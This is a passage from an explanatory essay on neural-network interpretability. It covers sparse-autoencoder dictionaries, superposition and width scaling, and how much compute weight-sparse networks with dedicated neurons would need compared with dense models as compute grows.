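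A unit can also fail to activate on some examples of its concept because another unit covers them. Suppose 5% of words start with S, and "short" makes up 1% of words. A dictionary with one unit for "starts with S" and another for "short" activates both units on "short". If each active unit adds 1 to the penalty, the average penalty is 0.06 per word. If the "short" unit's direction also includes the part for "starts with S", the first unit doesn't need to activate on "short". The reconstruction is just as good, and the average penalty falls to 0.05.

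Chanin and colleagues (2025), who make this argument, found such a case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. A unit that seemed to detect words starting with S didn't respond to "short". The dictionary objective can therefore favour a unit that responds to words starting with S except for certain ones, which probably isn't a feature of the model.

Small dictionaries have the opposite problem and merge features that often occur together. Large ones may also contain combinations. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. With only 2,304 units, about four of them active per direction, it explained 55% of the variance. This is consistent with many of the original directions representing combinations such as "French legal text".

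Retraining a dictionary from a different random start gives a slightly different set of units. In a small dictionary of 3,072 units, 94% had a close match in the second run. Adding up units across dictionaries is even less informative. Lieberum and colleagues caution that many of the 30 million units in Gemma Scope probably overlap, since neighbouring layers carry much of the same information.

The fact that people or language models can describe what most units respond to is also weak evidence that those units match features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries in which some of the weights stayed at their random starting values, or the directions could barely move from them. According to Shi and colleagues, these dictionaries scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well a description predicts a unit's activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Trained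 directions aren't arbitrary, though, because they did clearly better in a different test, which required editing a specific behaviour of GPT-2.

Splitting and duplication make the feature count too high, while merging and missing rare features make it too low, so a dictionary's size is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of features. Large dictionaries do show that one layer's activations contain more distinguishable patterns than the layer has neurons. It is not known how many of these patterns would need their own neuron in a monosemantic network.

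### Comparing the bills

If people only read the dictionaries, the original model still produces the output, so its loss doesn't change. The total compute is then the model's training compute plus the compute used for the dictionaries. For the 8-billion-parameter example, all 96 dictionaries bring the total to about 1.27 times the model's training compute. By contrast, training weight-sparse networks took 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense models.

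In a weight-sparse network, though, researchers examine the neurons that do the computing. A dictionary describes a model that still computes with shared neurons, and whatever the dictionary misses can still affect the output. Gao and colleagues also found that many randomly sampled activations of the units in their GPT-4 dictionary didn't fit a single meaning.

Dictionaries also take compute each time someone uses them. In the example, the language model needs about 16 billion operations per token. Scoring all the units at one place adds about half that, and scoring them at all 96 places takes about 50 times as much compute as running the model. Checking one unit against a fixed threshold takes about 8,200 operations, because it needs only that unit's encoder weights.

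Finding a known concept, however, may not require training a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on dictionary units with ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations. Shi and colleagues report that the ordinary classifiers did better on average in every setting tested, including those with little or mislabelled data. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

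The comparison is least certain for someone who wants every concept separated, because nobody knows how many units a complete set of dictionaries would need. If training that set takes far more compute than training the model did, as Anthropic expected, the multiplier is well above 2 and could exceed the multiplier for weight-sparse training.

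## Would more compute make dedicated neurons practical?

Bereska and Gavves wrote that networks with one concept per neuron may be impractical until orders of magnitude more compute is available. More compute lets developers build larger models, in which concepts may have less need to share neurons. It could also make designs practical that need many times the compute of a standard network.

### Wider layers have less interference

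In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to study how the loss depends on width. They set the probability of the *i*-th most common feature to be proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. A larger *α* makes the rare features rarer. Tokens in ordinary text follow this pattern with *α* close to 1.

The researchers also controlled how much the model's features overlapped, without changing the data. Weight decay, a standard training step that shrinks all weights slightly, made the model drop its rarer features. When they replaced it with a step that pulled the length of each feature's direction towards 1, the model kept nearly all features and gave them overlapping directions. At the same width, models with more overlap had a lower loss.

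In models that shared little, the loss came from the dropped features. Suppose there are a million features with an *α* of 1, and a layer gives each of the 10,000 most common ones its own dimension. The dropped features then make up about 32% of all feature occurrences. Doubling the width lowers this share to 27%, and lowering it to 16% takes ten times the original width.

In models whose features shared dimensions heavily, doubling the width *m* halved the loss. This follows from the earlier lower bound on overlaps. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be much below 1/*m*, and well-spread directions come close to that. The error that one active feature causes in another grows with their squared overlap, so the loss falls roughly as 1/*m*. In the toy model this held for many frequency patterns, though the loss fell even faster when *α* was above about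 1.5.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output layer of such a model has one direction for each token it can predict. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/*m*. The researchers also fitted the models' losses with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unavoidable uncertainty about the next word. The fitted exponent, $\alpha_m$, was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the first term.

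This is decent evidence about the output layer. However, polysemantic neurons are in the layers before it, and Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis doesn't measure those layers. The analysis also treats tokens as the features, and overlap between tokens is unavoidable, as the Llama 3 8B example showed.

The link between overlap and loss is also indirect. The wider models were deeper too, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from depth. Liu and colleagues argue that depth and width should make similar contributions if designers balance them well. They also cite a theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m* without superposition, because wider networks average out more independent noise, but they think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs.

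Larger models don't necessarily share less, even if the explanation is right. The toy models that shared heavily represented nearly all features at every width, and widening them only made the overlaps between features smaller.

### Wider layers also have room for rarer features

Widening a narrower layer can even increase sharing. *Emergent phases of superposition* describes toy models with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow models represented some features with clear directions and the rest with almost none, even though all the features were equally useful. As the layer widened, more features gained clear directions, until at a critical width all of them had one.

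The model represented the most features per dimension near this critical width. Up to that point, the number of represented features grew faster than the number of dimensions. Beyond it, the model had no more features to add, so further widening reduced the sharing. Below the critical width, most of the loss came from dropped features and depended only weakly on width. Above it, most of the loss came from interference and fell as 1/*m*. When some features were rarer than others, the model represented the rarest last, and the critical width was larger.

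Sharing continues beyond the critical width too. The model can store a leftover feature in the opposite direction to another one, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. With the numbers in this experiment, this removes about 200 times as much error as it adds. This holds even for the last leftover feature, so for rare, independent features the best arrangement involves sharing until each feature has its own dimension.

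We can't tell from these results whether a language model is above or below its critical width, since that depends on how many features are active on each token. The toy features are also independent, and the researchers haven't tested other architectures or losses. They cite related evidence from Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width that scaled the same way, the loss wouldn't fall past a certain level, apparently because the networks had dropped features.

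### Sharing may also speed up learning

If networks with shared neurons learn faster, developers could prefer them even when they have enough compute for more neurons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, using the teacher-student experiment mentioned earlier. The teacher multiplies each of 1,024 features by a fixed number, and the student learns to do the same. One student had a dimension for each feature. Others received the features through a fixed random projection into fewer dimensions, such as 512.

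The student without sharing learned the features one after another, starting with the most common. At one point in training it had learned about 400 of them and almost nothing about the rest. The random projection mixes common and rare features, so the sharing students improved on all features at about the same rate. In one setting, the theory predicts that the loss of the student without sharing falls as $t^{-0.09}$, where *t* is training time. The loss of the sharing students fell roughly as $t^{-1}$. At these rates, training ten times as long would reduce the loss by 19% without sharing and by about 90% with it.

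This advantage appeared only in the middle of training. A student with too few dimensions eventually reaches a loss it can't get below, while the loss of the student without sharing can keep falling towards zero.

The students also differed in more than the amount of sharing. The sharing students had a bias and a ReLU at the output, the other student had neither, and the exponent of 1 appeared only in students with both. Chen and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which learns rare features slowly because they seldom produce an update. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which makes relatively larger updates to weights with small training signals, so sharing might speed up their training less. The experiment also had no attention and only one layer between the two projections, so it doesn't show whether sharing speeds up the training of a language model.

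One result supports the idea that more compute reduces sharing. Chen and colleagues found that the student width with the lowest loss for a given compute budget roughly doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. The number of features was fixed at 1,024, so less sharing was best at larger budgets. In a language model, however, the number of useful features may grow with the budget.

### Do features grow faster than width?

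Width grows slowly as models get larger. The number of parameters in a transformer is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, and developers usually increase both. Liu and colleagues estimate from data on DeepMind's Chinchilla models that the number of parameters grows as the width to the power of 2.52. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters has layers about 2.5 times as wide.

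*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 combinations of depth and width in small models with up to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.46. At that rate, a model with ten times the parameters has layers only about 1.9 times wider. Training it takes 100 times the compute if developers increase the training data in proportion to the parameters. So 100 times the compute makes the layers only about 1.9 to 2.5 times wider.

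Suppose a layer has 4,000 neurons and 400,000 useful features, or 100 features per neuron. The table shows what happens if the layer becomes ten times wider.

| Growth in useful features | Features at 10× the width | Features per neuron | Width with one neuron per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 10 | 400,000 |
| Slower than width (square root of width) | 1.3 million | 32 | 40 million |
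| As fast as width | 4 million | 100 | Never |
| Faster than width (width to the power of 1.5) | 12.6 million | 316 | Never |

Even if the number of features stayed the same, the layer would have to be 100 times wider to give each feature its own neuron. Under the Chinchilla relation between width and parameters, a model that wide would have about 110,000 times as many parameters. Training it would take about 12 billion times the compute if the data grew in proportion. Widening only the feed-forward blocks would be a much better way to get dedicated neurons, because it would multiply those blocks' compute by only 100.

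Nobody has measured which row fits language models, but a rough calculation suggests the last one. If a model learns a feature once the feature has appeared some fixed number of times in the training text, and features follow the 1/*i* pattern, then a model trained on ten times as much text learns ten times as many features. That model also has ten times as many parameters, but its layers are only 2.5 times wider. Including the extra layers, it has about four times as many neurons. The number of features per neuron would therefore more than double.

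This argument assumes that concept frequencies follow the 1/*i* pattern found in tokens, but they may not. If they fell off much more steeply, the number of neurons could grow as fast as the number of concepts. A feature can also appear often enough to be learned without being useful enough to represent. Still, larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, as expected if they represent more features.

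So ordinary scaling alone probably won't stop neurons from representing several concepts at once. Liu and colleagues also note that recent growth beyond 70 billion parameters seems to have come mainly from adding layers.

### How long until a hundredfold multiplier is affordable?

Developers could instead choose a design with dedicated neurons and accept the extra compute. The only published estimate for such a design is that weight-sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Full separation may take even more, since many neurons in those networks still had several meanings.

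According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks AI, the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold per year. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold for the growth since 2020. If compute grows by a factor *g* per year, the largest training runs grow by a factor *M* in

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}$$

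If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, "orders of magnitude more compute" will be available within a few years. A 100-fold increase would take 2.9 years and a 1,000-fold increase 4.3 years.

Growth could slow, however. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose duration has grown about 1.4-fold per year. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold per year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI also points out that leading companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total supply of AI computing power. Once these companies use a much larger share of that supply, their growth will depend more on chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold per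 year.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Years for a multiplier of 10 | Years for 100 | Years for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 5× | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 4× | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 3.6× (runs stop getting longer) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 2.5× (same as chip sales) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The table shows when a developer could match *today's* dense models, but dense models will also have advanced by then. With fivefold growth and a multiplier of 100, a company that uses its largest training run of 2029 for a model with dedicated neurons gets roughly the performance of a dense model from 2026. Such models stay 2.9 years behind dense ones, however much compute becomes available, unless the multiplier falls.

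Better training methods let developers reach the same loss with less compute. If the improvements work equally well for both kinds of network, separated models will reach today's performance sooner but stay just as far behind dense ones. If they work only for dense networks, the multiple of compute that separated models need to match them will rise.

The delay also accounts only for training compute. Running a weight-sparse network increases compute by the same multiplier, so each answer from the separated model would take far more compute than one from the older dense model. A company might accept this for research but probably not for a product with many users.

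### Would the multiplier stay the same in large models?

Gao and colleagues estimated their multiplier using tiny models trained on Python code, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. One of their typical networks has about 400 million weights, including the zeros. If it saw each of the 35 billion tokens in their dataset once, training took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A comparable dense model would then have needed between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a billion times as much as the dense model would have needed.

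Small differences matter a lot over such a range. Suppose the part of the loss that more compute can remove falls as $C^{-a}$ for dense networks and as $C^{-b}$ for separated ones, where *C* is the training compute. The multiplier then changes with the dense model's compute as

$$M \propto C^{\,a/b-1}$$

If the two exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every size. If *b* is 10% smaller than *a*, the multiplier grows tenfold over nine orders of magnitude, from a range of 100 to 1,000 to a range of 1,000 to 10,000. If *b* is 10% larger, the multiplier falls to between about 15 and 150. No published experiment measures *b* precisely enough to rule out either case, or even larger differences between the exponents.

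Weak evidence suggests that the multiplier would rise. In the SoLU experiments, larger models lost more performance than smaller ones until the researchers added the LayerNorm. In Liu and colleagues' toy models, loss also fell more slowly with width when features didn't share dimensions, at least when feature frequencies followed a pattern like that of tokens. But those toy models used ordinary dense wiring and had one dimension for each feature they kept, so the trend could be different for a network that is wide but uses little arithmetic.

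### Can better designs close the gap?

Gao and colleagues write that networks with scattered nonzero weights are "unlikely to ever approach the efficiency of dense networks", and conclude that their method can't produce interpretable frontier models. Their reason is the hardware argument described earlier, about the space that wiring takes up on a chip.

Liu and colleagues recommend *more* superposition, which they think could let smaller models match larger ones. As a possible example, they mention nGPT, a transformer design that keeps its internal states and the rows of its weight tables at length 1. It performs better and trains faster, and they compare its constraint to the pull towards length 1 in their toy model. Crediting superposition for these gains is an interpretation, because the constraint may help for other reasons and they didn't measure how much superposition contributes.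 But if they are right, developers have an incentive to increase sharing, and dense networks could improve faster than separated ones.

However, Gao and colleagues see considerable room to improve their method and consider its remaining training problems solvable. They can believe this and still be pessimistic, because the multiplier could fall a long way without reaching 1. If compute grows fivefold a year, reducing the multiplier from 1,000 to 10 would shorten the delay from 4.3 years to 1.4. At a multiplier of 2, the delay would be about five months. Some developers might accept such a delay for a model they could understand, although competition would make even a short one unattractive.

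They are particularly interested in combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts. This could lower the multiplier because the chip would skip whole experts. It might also reduce sharing, because the network could have more nonzero weights without using all of them on every token. They haven't tested either effect.

The disagreement is partly about how much of the multiplier comes from sparsity itself, and how much from multiplying by zeros and inefficient training. An experiment could separate the two by training dense and sparse networks at several sizes, with well-tuned training for both, and comparing how many nonzero weights they need to reach the same loss. If the sparse networks needed about as many as the dense ones, or fewer, and this held as the networks grew, it would support the optimists.

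### Separated models that don't have to compete

A separated model could be useful even if it is always years behind frontier models. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of interpretable models, up to the capability of GPT-3. If sparse and dense models use similar mechanisms, researchers could find those mechanisms in the small sparse models and then look for them in frontier models.

Training a model as capable as GPT-3 with dedicated neurons may already be feasible. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If dedicated neurons multiply the compute needed by 100 to 1,000, the new model would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 6% to 60% of the compute used for Grok 4. However, the largest weight-sparse networks so far are much smaller, so the compute needed could be far outside this range.

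Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations between it and a dense model. One channel in the sparse model encodes whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. When they changed its value from double to single and translated the change through the bridges to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers chose the channels by hand.

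To save compute, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. It wouldn't explain the whole dense model, but it might help to check those behaviours.

All of these proposals depend on the sparse model working like the dense one. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starts. This is only weak evidence that they work alike, since some tokens are hard to predict by any mechanism. A model at the level of GPT-3 also lacks many abilities of current models, so studying it can't show how those abilities work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case dedicated neurons would help less, however much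 compute was available.
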